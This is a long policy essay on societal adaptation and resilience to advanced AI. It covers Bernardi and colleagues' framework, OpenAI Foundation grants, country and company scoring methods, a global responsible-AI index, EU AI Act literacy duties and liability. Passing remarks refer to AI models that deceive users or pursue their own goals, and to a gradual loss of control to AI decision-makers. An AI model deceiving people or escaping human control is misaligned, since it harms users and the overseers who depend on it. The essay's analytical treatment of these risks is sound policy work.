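In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) set out the framework that later work builds on. They knew of several groups discussing "AI resilience" but had seen no extended published work on it.

They describe harm from AI as a chain of five steps. A company develops a capability, the capability spreads to users, someone uses it in a potentially harmful way, an initial harm follows, and that leads to a wider impact. Their running example is spear phishing, in which a criminal sends emails tailored to particular people to trick them into giving the criminal access. The criminal automates the emails with a new model (use), gets into an arms manufacturer's files (initial harm) and sells them to a foreign state, which copies a weapon or learns how to defeat it (impact).

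Capability-modifying interventions act on the first two steps, by changing which AI capabilities companies develop or who can use them. A company might decline to build a model with a dangerous skill, train it to refuse certain requests, or release it to a few customers first. Adaptation acts on the other three steps. Avoidance makes the harmful use harder or riskier, for example by hiding staff contact details or prosecuting offenders. Defence stops the use from succeeding, perhaps by requiring a colleague's approval before anyone opens the most sensitive files. Remedy limits the damage afterwards, and the manufacturer might do this by having planted false documents among the real ones.

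Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as a society's capacity to keep adapting. The society adapts by repeatedly assessing the risks, choosing responses, carrying them out and measuring whether they work.

Suppose, with invented figures, that criminals make 1,000 phishing attempts a year, 5 per cent succeed, and each success costs £10,000. The expected loss is £500,000 a year. If avoidance halves the attempts, defence halves the success rate and remedy halves the cost of each success, these three fairly modest measures together cut the loss to £62,500, an eighth of what it was. But the calculation assumes the AI model does not change, as the definition of adaptation requires. If next year's model lets criminals make eight times as many attempts, the loss returns to £500,000.

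### Why not just control the models?

Bernardi and colleagues think controlling models will become harder and was never enough on its own. By one estimate, the computing used to train GPT-3 in 2020 cost at least $4.6 million. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3. If this continues, regulators would eventually have to supervise small firms and even individuals, which Bernardi and colleagues consider impractical and undesirable.

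Safeguards also fail. Some developers leave them off, users find ways around them, and models leak, as Meta's Llama did a week after the company gave researchers access. Restrictions block good uses as well as bad ones, since a model that blocks questions about virology is less useful to a medical student.

The argument from cost convincingly shows that many people will later be able to do what only the best model can do today. It does not show that the development of more capable models can't be delayed. Bernardi and colleagues allow that rules aimed at whichever models are most advanced at the time may remain more feasible than rules aimed at a fixed level of capability. Delaying the most advanced models would also delay the spread of their capabilities, leaving more time to adapt.

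Bernardi and colleagues compare capability-modifying interventions to cutting emissions, and cite an OECD estimate that 27 per cent of climate finance goes to adaptation. The comparison supports pursuing both these interventions and adaptation, but it doesn't fully hold. People who promote sea walls don't usually offer them as a reason to emit more, whereas Bernardi and colleagues say one advantage of adaptation is that it could make open release safer (publishing a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run it). They define adaptation with diffusion held fixed, but argue for it partly because it would let diffusion increase.

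Wider release may be justified, since open models allow outside scrutiny and may stop a few companies from dominating the market. But it also offsets some of the safety gained through adaptation. If an open release doubled the phishing attempts, the loss would rise from £62,500 to £125,000, still far below £500,000. An assessment of the programme should count that increase.

### Who acts and who pays?

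Bernardi and colleagues apply the framework to election manipulation, terrorist cyberattacks on infrastructure, and a gradual loss of control to AI decision-makers. They list 20 measures as examples, without vouching for any. They usually indicate who would act but seldom who would pay, so the payers below are inferred from the kind of measure.

| Who acts | Measures | Who would probably pay |
|---|---|---|
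| Governments | Criminalise election interference; investigate elections; rerun some; make agreements against cyberterrorism; detect intrusions; limit automated decisions; require human oversight; protect whistleblowers; remove harmful AI decision-makers; run awareness campaigns | Taxpayers, and organisations that must comply |
| Social media and other technology companies | Check that users are human; record where images and videos come from; detect AI-made content | The companies, and users who must prove they are human |
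| Infrastructure operators and cities | Use AI for cyber defence; share information about attacks; install backups; plan repairs | Customers and taxpayers |
| Organisations that rely on AI decisions | Audit decisions; report incidents | Those organisations |
| Unspecified | Compensate victims of cyberattacks | Whoever funds the scheme |

The criticism that resilience shifts burdens onto households doesn't fit this list well. Awareness campaigns encourage voters to judge what they see more carefully, but governments and large organisations carry out most of the measures. Householders have far more to do under English flood policy.

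The table, though, gives the companies that build the most advanced models very little to do. This is mostly because the definition treats any measure that changes a model or restricts access to it as capability-modifying, which puts it on a different list. A hospital that buys backup power in case of AI-assisted attacks is paying to protect itself from a risk that an AI company may have helped to cause. Whether that is unfair depends on what the company has to do and pay elsewhere, which a list of adaptations can't show.

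Governments could fund compensation within the framework through a levy on AI companies, much as Flood Re draws on a levy on insurers. Compensation would still count as a remedy because it acts after the initial harm, although a large enough levy would also affect what companies chose to build. Bernardi and colleagues mention compensation as a way to spread costs but don't say who should pay.

### Adaptation that changes the models

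Bernardi and colleagues ask developers to test models before release and report the risks. They also recommend staged release, in which a company makes a model available gradually. They classify this as a way of controlling diffusion, but include it among their nine recommendations because it gives society more time to adapt.

The first step of Bernardi and colleagues' cycle depends on disclosure by AI companies, because outsiders can't assess a risk they don't know about. Useful disclosures would include the registration of large training runs and statistics on how people use a model. Bernardi and colleagues noted that the UK's AI Safety Institute, a government body that evaluates models, had not received access to frontier models before their release. A society that relies on adaptation therefore needs some power over AI companies, at least enough to make them disclose this information.

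They also suggest defending against loss of control with research to make AI systems act as people wish even where nobody can supervise them. This would change the models rather than the society around them.

The history of road safety also blurs the boundary. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, an essay by a member of the same team, points out that road deaths began to fall around 1970 although the number of vehicles kept growing. It credits crumple zones, seat belts and airbags, along with speed limits and changing attitudes to drink-driving. Several of those measures required manufacturers to redesign their cars. If cars are the precedent, AI companies should expect to redesign their models while the rest of society adapts to them.

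Bernardi and colleagues worried that readers might take their work "as a call to de-emphasise capability-modifying interventions". They added that successful adaptation shouldn't free developers to make risky releases. This is close to the fear of crowding out, and to their credit they raised it themselves. But the nudge experiments suggest that readers may also need to be told how much harm adaptation would leave unaddressed.

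The cycle of trying a response and measuring the result also only works if society survives its mistakes. Bernardi and colleagues accept that some risks could do permanent damage if a path to harm goes unchecked even briefly. Learning from incidents would come too late for those risks, which strengthens the case for acting on development or diffusion.

### "There is no way to align fire"

The largest sums attached to AI resilience come from the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the AI company OpenAI. In March 2026 its chair, Taylor (2026), in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, announced that Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of the company, would run the programme. In June Zaremba, in *Resilience in the age of AI*, named four areas for its first grants:

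- Biosecurity, including early detection of outbreaks, cleaner indoor air, and controls on the materials needed to make a pathogen.
- Cybersecurity, especially for important organisations that can't afford to defend themselves.
- Model safety, including independent testing and research on models that deceive people or pursue goals of their own.
- The effects of AI on young people's learning, relationships and development.

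The first two areas are mostly adaptation. Model safety is capability-modifying, and Zaremba hopes that the research on young people will influence how companies design their products. So the Foundation doesn't treat dangerous AI purely as something to adapt to. But Bernardi and colleagues say that companies can also choose not to develop systems with certain harmful capabilities, and Zaremba's plan includes no such measure. It covers how to make models safer and how to protect people from them, and assumes that companies will build them.

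Zaremba argues that AI is on the same trajectory as fire and electricity, only faster. Fire burned cities down until people developed fire-resistant materials, hydrants, fire brigades and building codes. Electricity reached Manhattan in 1882 and caused fires and electrocutions. Some cities debated giving it up, but societies instead introduced insulated wires, circuit breakers, independent testing by Underwriters Laboratories and a National Electrical Code.

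Much of this history involves controlling the source of the danger. Insulation keeps the current in the wire, and building codes restrict what builders may do. So the example of electricity supports strict rules for AI companies at least as well as it supports grants to the people around them. Governments can also ban a dangerous part of a general technology without banning the whole technology. Drivers kept using petrol after governments banned the lead in it, and a rule against one AI capability could work the same way.

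Zaremba calls speed the one critical difference between AI and earlier technologies. Resilience to fire took millennia and resilience to electricity took decades, but we have only years to build it for AI. If protections are falling behind, we could slow the technology until they catch up or build them faster, and Zaremba argues only for building them faster. Bernardi and colleagues recommend staged release partly to gain time, so a person can support resilience without taking the pace of AI as given.

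He was blunter in an interview. *OpenAI's quiet co-founder steps out* (Heath, 2026) quotes him as saying, "There is no way to align fire. There is no way to align electricity." Aligning an AI system means making it act as people intend. In Heath's account, the remark comes soon after a comment that even the safest models wouldn't solve the problem of lost jobs. It makes more sense as a point about jobs, because a perfectly obedient model can still put a translator out of work. Taken literally, it is odd, since he funds alignment research and calls the alignment problem critical in his own essay. It is also a poor argument about models that deceive their users, because those models are not aligned.

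Heath also reports that Zaremba is using a memoir of the campaign against smallpox as a guidebook, although that campaign is an example of prevention.

### What has the Foundation paid for?

In June, Zaremba said the programme was finalising more than $130 million in grants, about half of one per cent of the Foundation's $25 billion pledge. Heath's newsletter described the full $25 billion as a bet on AI resilience, but the pledge also covers life sciences and curing diseases, and neither Taylor nor Zaremba said how the Foundation would divide it.

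One grant with published details gave SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, $17.2 million to detect new pathogens. Its staff sequence the genetic material in wastewater and nasal swabs without deciding in advance which germs to look for, so they could detect an engineered virus that no one had anticipated. They aim to cut the time from sample to result from fourteen days to three, and to take swabs in three more cities.

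The burden-shifting critique does not easily apply to this grant, because households have nothing to buy or learn, and early warning protects even people who have never heard of it. SecureBio says that protecting a whole country would take far more money, and it is unclear who will pay. It hopes the project will show governments and other donors what a larger system would cost.

SecureBio also evaluates AI companies' models, including OpenAI's, for biological risks. The grant can fund only the detection work and doesn't restrict what SecureBio publishes. A separate team with its own budget does the evaluations. These arrangements remove the most direct conflict of interest, although an organisation that hopes for another grant may still hesitate to offend the donor.

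The Foundation also funds work in other areas. In *Public Data for Health*, Mahajan and Trefethen (2026) announced more than $125 million for scientific datasets, under the life sciences half of the pledge. A separate fund gave $50 million to 163 American nonprofits (OpenAI Foundation, *Supporting Communities*, 2026). A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), puts the grants approved over eight months at $1 billion, with several hundred million already paid out, but doesn't break them down by programme.

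The Foundation's wealth depends on OpenAI's value. At the end of 2025, it held about $167 billion in OpenAI equity and share rights (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*, 2026). If OpenAI grows, the Foundation can spend more on protecting people from AI, but it would have less to spend if a strict limit on AI development lowered the company's value. This is a good reason for governments not to let the Foundation decide the balance between adaptation and prevention, though it doesn't show that Zaremba chose his four areas to protect OpenAI.

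### Resilience through access

OpenAI's version of the idea treats wide access to AI as part of what makes society safer. Announcing a grant for independent alignment research, the company described "democratization, 'AI resilience,' and iterative deployment" as essential, because AI may advance quickly and nobody can predict exactly how. Bernardi and colleagues argue more narrowly for giving defenders early access. The best models are usually ahead of publicly available ones, so defenders who use them first could repair weaknesses before attackers find them.

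OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, launched in September 2026, commits $1 billion to subsidised access to its cybersecurity models, training and technical support for people who protect essential services. Its *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* gives vetted developers and US government partners access to a biology model. OpenAI therefore uses "resilience" for restricting access as well as widening it. Choosing who may use a model is what Bernardi and colleagues call a capability-modifying intervention.

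The British government has adopted a similar arrangement. It is putting £100 million into an AI biosecurity lab, while OpenAI and Anthropic are adding up to £200 million in credits and model access rather than cash (Stan, 2026, *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*). The lab will use AI to detect biological threats and develop vaccines (Moon, 2026, *The UK is investing $134 million into an AI Biosecurity Lab*).

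Credits are worth having if the lab would otherwise have bought the same access. But the companies set the price, so the headline figure is higher than what they give up. If running the models costs the companies half of what they charge, £200 million of credits costs them £100 million, or less if the lab doesn't use all the credits.

Taxpayers and AI companies therefore share the cost of the British lab, which is better for the public than paying for all of it. In the longer term, a water company that builds its defences around a subsidised model risks becoming dependent on it and may have to pay full price later. It would also be paying an AI company for protection against threats that the company's own products help create.

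### Scoring a country

Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, propose measuring how ready a country is with three groups of indicators. Vulnerability covers background conditions such as poverty and weak public services. Coping capacity is what a country can do just after a shock, which might depend on its medical stockpiles or cybersecurity staff. Adaptive capacity covers longer-term policies, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA.

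They tried the framework on Australia, using published data on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological attacks. They found room for improvement in stockpiles and the cybersecurity workforce. But they couldn't say whether Australia was resilient enough, because they had no agreed standard and no scores for other countries.

Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge that coping preserves an existing system, while adaptation and transformation may require changing it, a tension familiar to critics of resilience. They respond by treating transformation as part of adaptive capacity, and their examples of that capacity include AI-driven prediction of threats and continuous retraining. These could be very useful, but they are much more limited than the new political and economic rules that Pelling calls transformation. A country could score well without its citizens gaining any say over how companies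 develop AI.

They also accept that the framework is "not fully neutral", since someone has to choose which risks to count, and they want affected communities to take part in that choice. For now they leave out loss of control over AI because researchers haven't defined it well enough to measure a society's readiness for it. A government that relied only on the scores could therefore neglect a danger that has no indicator.

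The scores might also affect what AI companies do. Gandhi and colleagues suggest that a model with some offensive cyber skills may be a lower priority in a country that is resilient to cyberattacks. They add that a poor score might lead a developer to make the model refuse more requests. So adaptation could weaken or strengthen safeguards, depending on the country. But cyberattacks cross borders. If developers relax a model's safeguards for users in a well-defended country, a criminal there can use it against a hospital in a poorly defended one.

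### Given, or inevitable?

Bernardi and colleagues ask how to reduce the harm from a given capability at a given level of diffusion. They assume both for the sake of analysis, much as an engineer can calculate whether a bridge would stand in a 100-mile-an-hour wind without forecasting one. Such an assumption needs only to be useful, whereas supporters of the inevitability claim, which holds that AI development will go ahead whatever societies decide, need evidence about companies, governments and their rivals.

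One way to tell them apart is to check whether an author elsewhere treats AI development as something that could change. Bernardi and colleagues do, since they list not building a system as an option and recommend staged release. Gandhi and colleagues do to a lesser degree, since they expect developers to adjust safeguards in response to a score. Taylor says that more capable AI "inevitably" creates new challenges, but someone who wanted to stop AI development could agree with that.

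Zaremba comes closer to claiming that AI's advance is inevitable. He writes unconditionally of AI systems that will approach "and eventually surpass" human-level intelligence, and he compares AI to technologies that societies kept. Heath concluded that Zaremba and OpenAI were comfortable presenting AI's advance as inevitable. But "inevitable" is Heath's word, and Zaremba doesn't write that societies couldn't choose otherwise.

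A working assumption that AI development will continue can have much the same effect as a claim that it is unstoppable if nobody revisits the assumption. Suppose a government sets up a resilience office and tells it to take AI development as given. The office finds that backup systems costing £3 million would prevent £5 million of harm, a net gain of £2 million. Restricting one model would cost £2 million and prevent £6 million of harm, a net gain of £4 million, but that option is outside the office's remit. Unless another department considers it, the government will miss the better option, even though nobody has argued that AI is unstoppable.

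Whether it is reasonable to take AI development as given also depends on who is making that assumption. A hospital can't stop a company from training a model, so the assumption is realistic for a hospital. A national government can do more, because it can pass laws. The OpenAI Foundation controls one of the leading developers, so it can't reasonably treat what OpenAI builds as given, though it can treat what other companies build that way. Zaremba could reply that rivals would go ahead even if OpenAI held back. They might, but he would need evidence for that prediction.

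## Who is being asked to adapt to AI, and who is being regulated?

Hospitals and most workers, parents and schoolchildren have to accept AI models as companies make them. If governments train these people to cope with AI while asking little of the companies that build and sell it, the burden-shifting charge would fit AI policy better than English flood policy. The best international evidence suggests that governments find it easier to train people than to protect them, but it is much weaker evidence about who bears the burden.

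### Skills in 72 countries, labour protection in 39

*Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) compares how 135 countries govern AI, using evidence from November 2023 to September 2025. A researcher for each country looked for frameworks (laws, strategies and guidelines) and initiatives (practical steps the government had taken, such as running a course or setting up a public register). Reviewers then checked their findings.

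Seventy-two countries had frameworks on retraining workers, but only 39 had frameworks to protect workers from AI, for example from discrimination by hiring software. Seventy-one had frameworks on AI literacy (roughly, the knowledge people need to use AI and understand its risks), while 55 had frameworks on children's rights. Adams and colleagues also report activity on AI literacy in 106 countries, but that count includes countries with an initiative and no framework, so comparing it with the 55 would exaggerate the gap.

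They conclude that governments often find it easier to teach people to live with AI than to insist on safe and fair systems. They warn against "shifting the burden of adaptation onto individuals" and object to asking children, workers and low-income communities to become more resilient to systems that governments barely control. Tierney or Neocleous could have made much the same argument about disasters.

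The rest of the index complicates this conclusion. Transparency is the most common subject, with frameworks in 78 countries, and human oversight of AI is as common as retraining. Rules on these subjects mostly apply to whoever builds or runs a system. In their documents, governments make demands of institutions about as often as they offer training to individuals.

The imbalance is clearer in what governments have done.

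| Subject | Countries with a framework | Countries with an initiative |
|---|---|---|
| AI literacy | 71 | 86 |
| Training for public servants | 66 | 78 |
| Retraining workers | 72 | 77 |
| Transparency | 78 | 38 |
| Children's rights | 55 | 37 |
| Human oversight | 72 | 35 |
| Labour protection | 39 | 30 |
| Disclosing the government's own AI systems | 24 | 22 |

Adams and colleagues looked at how governments had put their frameworks into practice and found that the three most common kinds of initiative were all forms of training. They found courses and workshops in 70 countries and independent oversight bodies in 28.

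This needn't mean that anyone set out to shift a burden. In a foreword to the index, Vilas Dhar, who runs the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, blames funders and campaigners as well as governments. He thinks they favour literacy campaigns because such work is easy to measure and fund, and few people oppose it. The researchers could also count only what they could find, and a course leaves more public evidence than a regulator quietly making a company change its product. Some people on these courses are officials who will buy or supervise AI, so teaching them may improve regulation.

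### Where is the gap?

Outside Europe, 47 of 103 countries have a framework on retraining, but only 14 have one on labour protection. In Africa, 13 of 39 countries have a framework on retraining and two have one on labour protection. The numbers are equal in Europe, where 25 of 32 countries have each kind of framework, and in South and Central America, where six of 14 do.

So the charge applies mainly to places where workers label data and moderate content for AI companies based elsewhere. Adams and colleagues cite reports that these workers face low pay, traumatic material and punishing productivity targets. A course in using AI would do little about these problems. Their governments may want to do more, but Dhar argues that they lack bargaining power because they depend on foreign technology, money and infrastructure.

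Europe's figures overstate the protection people currently have. The researchers accepted the EU's AI Act, along with its data protection and online platform laws, as evidence of binding rules on ten subjects, including labour protection and children's rights. But the EU has since delayed part of the Act. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as employment and education, will apply from December 2027 instead of August 2026, and those for high-risk systems built into regulated products will apply from August 2028. Other European laws still protect workers, and the delay doesn't affect the Act's bans on some uses of AI.

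### What a count of frameworks leaves out

Suppose a call centre replaces some of its staff with software that saves it £15,000 a year for each job lost. One worker who loses her job takes an eight-week retraining course. In one country, the government pays the £2,000 fee and she goes without £3,500 in wages. In another, the law makes the employer cover both the fee and the wages. Both countries would count as having a retraining framework, although the worker loses £3,500 in the first and nothing in the second.

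The country totals also count a binding law and an aspirational strategy the same, although the index's scores give more credit to binding rules. The difference matters most in developing countries, where frameworks were non-binding in 78 per cent of the cases in which they covered a subject, compared with 42 per cent in developed countries.

A burden has shifted only if someone else used to carry it, and the index can't establish that either. Fifteen countries have added labour protection frameworks since its first edition in 2024, so protection is slowly increasing. Workers facing new kinds of software mostly never had a legal safeguard against it, just as English householders had no legal right to flood defences. Their situation could still count as responsibilization under O'Malley's definition, which includes tasks nobody had recognised before, but the simpler complaint is that governments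 have left workers exposed to a new risk.

The index also gives little evidence that training displaces protection. Regions where more countries have AI literacy frameworks tend to have more countries with frameworks on children's rights. Of the eight Caribbean countries, one has the first and none has the second, while in Europe 25 have the first and 25 the second. Nigeria has a large technical training programme and a binding law that requires a parent's or guardian's consent before anyone processes a child's data. Capable governments may do more of both training and protection, like the European cities that cut emissions and also adapted to climate change.

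A 2025 law in Uruguay protects people who work through digital platforms. It sets a minimum rate of pay, limits working time, and makes companies disclose the main factors in automated decisions about workers. Workers can demand a written explanation if software suspends or dismisses them, and those who are self-employed can bargain collectively. A driver can object to a decision without understanding the algorithm behind it, although she still needs time and perhaps a union's help to use these rights.

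### Checking the answer yourself

Companies can give people the task of guarding against AI errors without any government framework. Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado (2025), in *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability*, give the example of the small notice under ChatGPT: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." They contrast it with the confident tone of the answers and cite a study in which AI assistants misrepresented news content 45 per cent of the time. Newer models may do better, but users are still expected to check important information themselves.

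Suppose someone asks a chatbot 20 questions a week that matter to her, and each answer takes five minutes to check. Checking them all takes about 87 hours a year. If the company then cuts the errors from two answers in 20 to one, she still has to check all 20, because she can't tell which answer is wrong. Fewer errors will reduce her losses but not the time she spends checking, unless the company can show her which answers to trust. She will probably stop checking and accept the occasional loss.

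This resembles the arrangement that critics of resilience most fear. The user has a duty to check the chatbot's answers, spends time doing so, and may be blamed for an error, while the company decides how the product works. Whether a burden has moved depends on what the chatbot replaced. Someone who used to read a newspaper relied on an editor to check the facts and now has to check them herself, whereas someone who used to ask strangers on a web forum already had to do her own checking.

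Maitra and colleagues worry more about blame than about lost time. They begin with fans who criticised Taylor Swift for allegedly using AI in a music video, and argue that judging individuals this way takes attention away from companies and governments. They see the same tendency to judge individuals in coverage of student cheating, and in workplaces that promote AI and then look down on the people who use it. They report that nearly half of American workers hide their use of AI to avoid being judged.

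Maitra and colleagues' best example is environmental. After Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that polite messages to chatbots waste money and computing power, some people called on users to stop saying thank you. Maitra and colleagues point out that chatbots suggest follow-up questions to keep people typing, and that how companies build models and power data centres matters far more. Users would struggle to choose a greener model anyway, because very few governments make companies disclose how much energy or water their AI uses. Adams and colleagues found frameworks on AI's environmental effects in only 36 countries, six of them with legal force.

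They make the same complaint about companion apps, which people use for friendship or romance. Character.ai reminds users that they aren't talking to a real person, and Replika warns that its AI "is not equipped to give advice". They ask why teenagers can use an app so freely if it is misleading enough to need such a notice. This is a good question about teenagers, but it is weaker as an objection to warnings in general, because medicines carry warnings too and we don't conclude that nobody should sell them. However, a regulator checks a medicine before it goes on sale, so the warning is an additional safeguard.

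The larger claim that moral judgements about individuals crowd out collective action goes further than the evidence. Maitra and colleagues say studies of climate debates establish that judging individuals and calling for collective action are often mutually exclusive, because public attention is limited. But experiments by Hagmann, Ghasemi and their colleagues on individual and systemic climate measures gave conflicting results. A warning label is also different from a scolding, and it shifts blame only if the company or a court later uses it against the person who was misled.

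### The case for relying on users

Users can sometimes catch errors that nobody else could. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, asked 960 people in the United States to react to situations involving a fictional chatbot called Waso. In one, you are cooking for a friend with a nut allergy and ask Waso for recipes. A company can make a chatbot like this much more reliable, but the company can't read the label on the jar in your kitchen. Chatbots have so many uses that their makers can't foresee every situation where a mistake would be dangerous.

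Maitra and colleagues accept part of this. They think courts were right to punish lawyers who cited cases that AI had made up, because checking sources is a lawyer's job. They also don't want to excuse deliberate misuse. So the disagreement is over when a company may count a user's vigilance as part of its safety plan.

Asking users to guard against AI's errors seems reasonable when they can see the error, know enough to recognise it and have time to act. A lawyer with a list of citations meets all three conditions, while a lonely 14-year-old talking to a companion app may meet none. Li and colleagues found that people were widely aware of failures they could see in an answer, such as invented facts, but were often unaware of failures that began earlier, such as a developer's careless collection of data, and so couldn't guard against them.

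The user is not always the person at risk. If a company uses AI to sort job applications, the manager is the user, and the rejected applicant never sees the output. Teaching the applicant about AI won't let her check the decision, though a right to an explanation might.

In surveys, people don't place responsibility for AI's risks on companies alone. Many of Li and colleagues' respondents wanted users and the public to help deal with the risks, as well as government and industry. The same article summarises two earlier studies. Lima and colleagues found that people overwhelmingly blamed either the developers or the users of an algorithm that had done harm. David and colleagues found that American adults gave governments and individuals significantly more responsibility for governing AI than they gave corporations.

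The two earlier studies don't necessarily conflict, because one was about who was at fault after a harm and the other was about who should govern AI. A critic might read the second as evidence that responsibilization has worked and Americans now see AI as something to manage for themselves, but Americans may just distrust corporations too much to want them in charge. Neither study can show who ends up bearing the burden, for the same reason that the Australian survey on crime control couldn't.

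### The EU's literacy duty

Until this year, Article 4 of the EU's AI Act required companies that supply AI systems, and organisations that use them, to do their best to ensure "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. The duty began in February 2025, according to Interface's policy brief *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (2026).

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to remove the AI literacy requirement for organisations. The Commission and the member states would instead have encouraged organisations to train people, according to Cuatrecasas. The European Parliament objected, and the final law, part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, kept a weaker version that took effect on 27 July 2026. Organisations must now "take measures to support the development" of their staff's AI literacy. Under a new sentence in the law, shown in Osborne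 Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), they need not guarantee any particular level of literacy for any individual.

The duty falls on the employer, so this isn't responsibilization in the usual sense. A hospital that uses AI to read scans has to help its radiographers understand the software, and can't just leave them to find a course themselves. The Commission's original plan would have moved this work from companies to public authorities, and taxpayers would probably have paid for it.

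The weaker wording may still affect staff. Under the old text, a radiographer who had sat through one short webinar could argue that the hospital hadn't done its best to train her to a sufficient level. The new text makes it easier for the hospital to reply that it supported her learning. If she then misses a tumour that the software also missed, her training record might count against her. These effects will depend on how regulators and courts interpret the new text, which they have had for only a few months.

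Article 4 also leaves out most of the people AI affects. The Act's definition of AI literacy mentions "affected persons", but employers have to train only their staff and others who operate AI for them. A hospital, for example, must consider its patients when it plans the training, but it doesn't have to teach them anything. It seems right not to burden patients with training, but they then depend on the Act's other duties for protection, and the EU has postponed many of those.

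### Careful consumers

Lund and Teel (2026), in *AI Literacy*, object to what AI literacy training usually contains. They looked at four frameworks, from the US Department of Labor, Penn State University, UNESCO, and the European Commission with the OECD. They argue that all four teach people to operate AI, check its output and use it responsibly, but include little of substance on how companies gather training data or how citizens could take part in governing AI. Drawing on the Brazilian educator Paulo Freire, they say that students learn to adapt to the world rather than transform it.

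Like many critics of resilience, Lund and Teel draw on Foucault. Their worry resembles the one about flood courses that never mention who decides on the embankment. They accept that people need practical skills, such as recognising false answers and protecting their privacy, but would add lessons on the economics of AI and how governments regulate it.

Their explanation for the gap is less convincing. They say that the institutions producing AI literacy courses typically also create AI systems, but none of their four examples comes from an AI company. They also report that UNESCO calls students "co-creators" and that the Commission and OECD want learners to be more than consumers. A simpler explanation may be that schools can test whether a pupil spots a false answer much more easily than whether she can influence AI policy.

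Their remedy also requires that people have somewhere to use what they learn. Adams and colleagues found national AI policies in 73 countries, and governments had consulted civil society groups while drafting 37 of them. Only 25 of the policies provided for such groups to participate or exercise oversight afterwards. Teaching students how to take part in governing AI gives them another task but no more power if their country offers no way to do it.

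### Who pays after the harm?

Liability rules decide who has to pay when an AI system harms someone. They can also affect whether anyone prevents the harm.

Suppose 1,000 clinics use the same AI system to manage their records. Each year, each clinic has a 1 per cent chance of an error that costs it £100,000, so the clinics together lose £1 million in an average year. The developer could halve the risk for all of them with a safeguard that costs £200,000 a year. A clinic could halve its own risk by paying someone £800 a year to check the system, but this would save it only £500 a year on average, so it won't.

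If the clinics bear their own losses, the developer gains from the safeguard only if clinics can tell that its product is safer and will pay more for it. If the developer has to compensate them, spending £200,000 on the safeguard saves it £500,000. The clinics would probably pay some of the cost through higher prices, much as householders pay for Flood Re, but they and the developer would together be £300,000 better off.

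Making the developer pay for everything could also make clinics less careful. A clinic that knew it would always get its money back might give the software access to files it didn't need. It makes sense to divide liability according to what each side could have prevented.

The Digital Omnibus divides responsibility in roughly this way, but through a ban instead of compensation. It prohibits AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. Cuatrecasas explains that a supplier breaks the rule if its system is meant to make such material, or if such material is a foreseeable and repeatable result and the supplier hasn't taken reasonable technical precautions. An organisation that uses the system breaks the rule only by using it for that purpose. A supplier therefore can't defend itself just by saying that its terms of service forbid this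 use.

Australia responded to the same harm by targeting the sender instead. A 2024 law described by Adams and colleagues makes it a crime to send sexual material of an adult without consent, including material made with AI. This is fair, since punishing someone for abuse does not shift a burden onto him. But a victim has to find out who sent the material, and by then it may have spread.

Redress is patchy in most of the world. Adams and colleagues found frameworks on redress in 58 countries and initiatives in 33. They argue that responsibility becomes meaningful to people when they can challenge a decision and get a remedy.

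Altman told a US Senate hearing in 2025 that OpenAI wanted to give adults a lot of freedom and "trust them to be responsible with the tool". Maitra and colleagues infer that if something goes wrong, the user would probably be blamed rather than the system's weak safeguards. They may be right, but Altman was talking about what adults should be allowed to do. A company could give its customers freedom and still agree to compensate the people its product injures. Maitra and colleagues want the law to provide for compensation and for powers to recall or discontinue a harmful product.

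### What could institutions be made to do?

Governments could start with their own use of AI. Only 24 of the 135 countries have frameworks that require public bodies to disclose the AI systems they use, the lowest figure for any subject in the index. Canada requires federal departments to assess automated systems that affect individuals and to publish information about them. The Netherlands has a public register of government algorithms. A person who has lost a benefit can't challenge the software behind the decision if she doesn't know software was involved. Adams and colleagues make this disclosure their first priority, followed by properly funded oversight bodies and binding rules where harms are serious and foreseeable.

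*Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method that Gandhi and colleagues used to score how well countries could cope with AI. It examines whether a company makes the society around it easier or harder to harm. It focuses on AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out tasks with some independence, and on the companies that provide them to others.

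They use 16 indicators. Four concern vulnerability, such as how many important services use a company's agents and how much the agents may do without approval. Another four cover coping, such as whether someone can stop an agent quickly and whether the company repairs the harm it causes. The other eight cover adaptation, including outside testing and public incident reports.

Simons and colleagues tried the method on 21 public documents from Microsoft, using keywords to find 142 relevant passages and then reading them. The documents were strongest where safety also helps Microsoft sell products, such as security software and tools that verify an agent's identity. They were weaker on firm limits set in advance, duties to shut agents down in an emergency, and help for people harmed by an agent. Many uses that Microsoft treats as sensitive trigger an internal notification rather than a ban,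 and its guidance shifts responsibility for safe use to customers.

That last finding is the closest thing here to direct evidence of a company shifting a burden, though the customers are often large organisations that can look after themselves. The documents show only what Microsoft has said publicly, which may be more or less than it does, and one company can't represent a whole industry. Counting passages would have been misleading, just as counting frameworks can mislead readers of the index. Limits on risk and the repair of errors were among the subjects with the most passages, yet Microsoft's commitments on both were weak.

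Simons and colleagues know the objection that talk of resilience passes responsibility to people further down the line, who must then "adjust", but their method only partly avoids it. One of the 16 indicators gives a company credit for tools that let customers configure and control their own agents. These tools are useful to a bank with a security team, but they leave a small charity with work it may not be able to do. The company's profile improves in both cases. A fairer indicator would also measure how safe the agent is with its default settings.

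The method does not itself oblige anyone to act. Simons and colleagues suggest that governments could later make the most important measures compulsory, and the Microsoft case gives some idea of where they would need to. A company will probably build security tools without being told to, because it can sell them. It has much less reason to publish its failures or compensate a stranger its agent has harmed.

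## Is adaptation the only response left to dangerous AI development?

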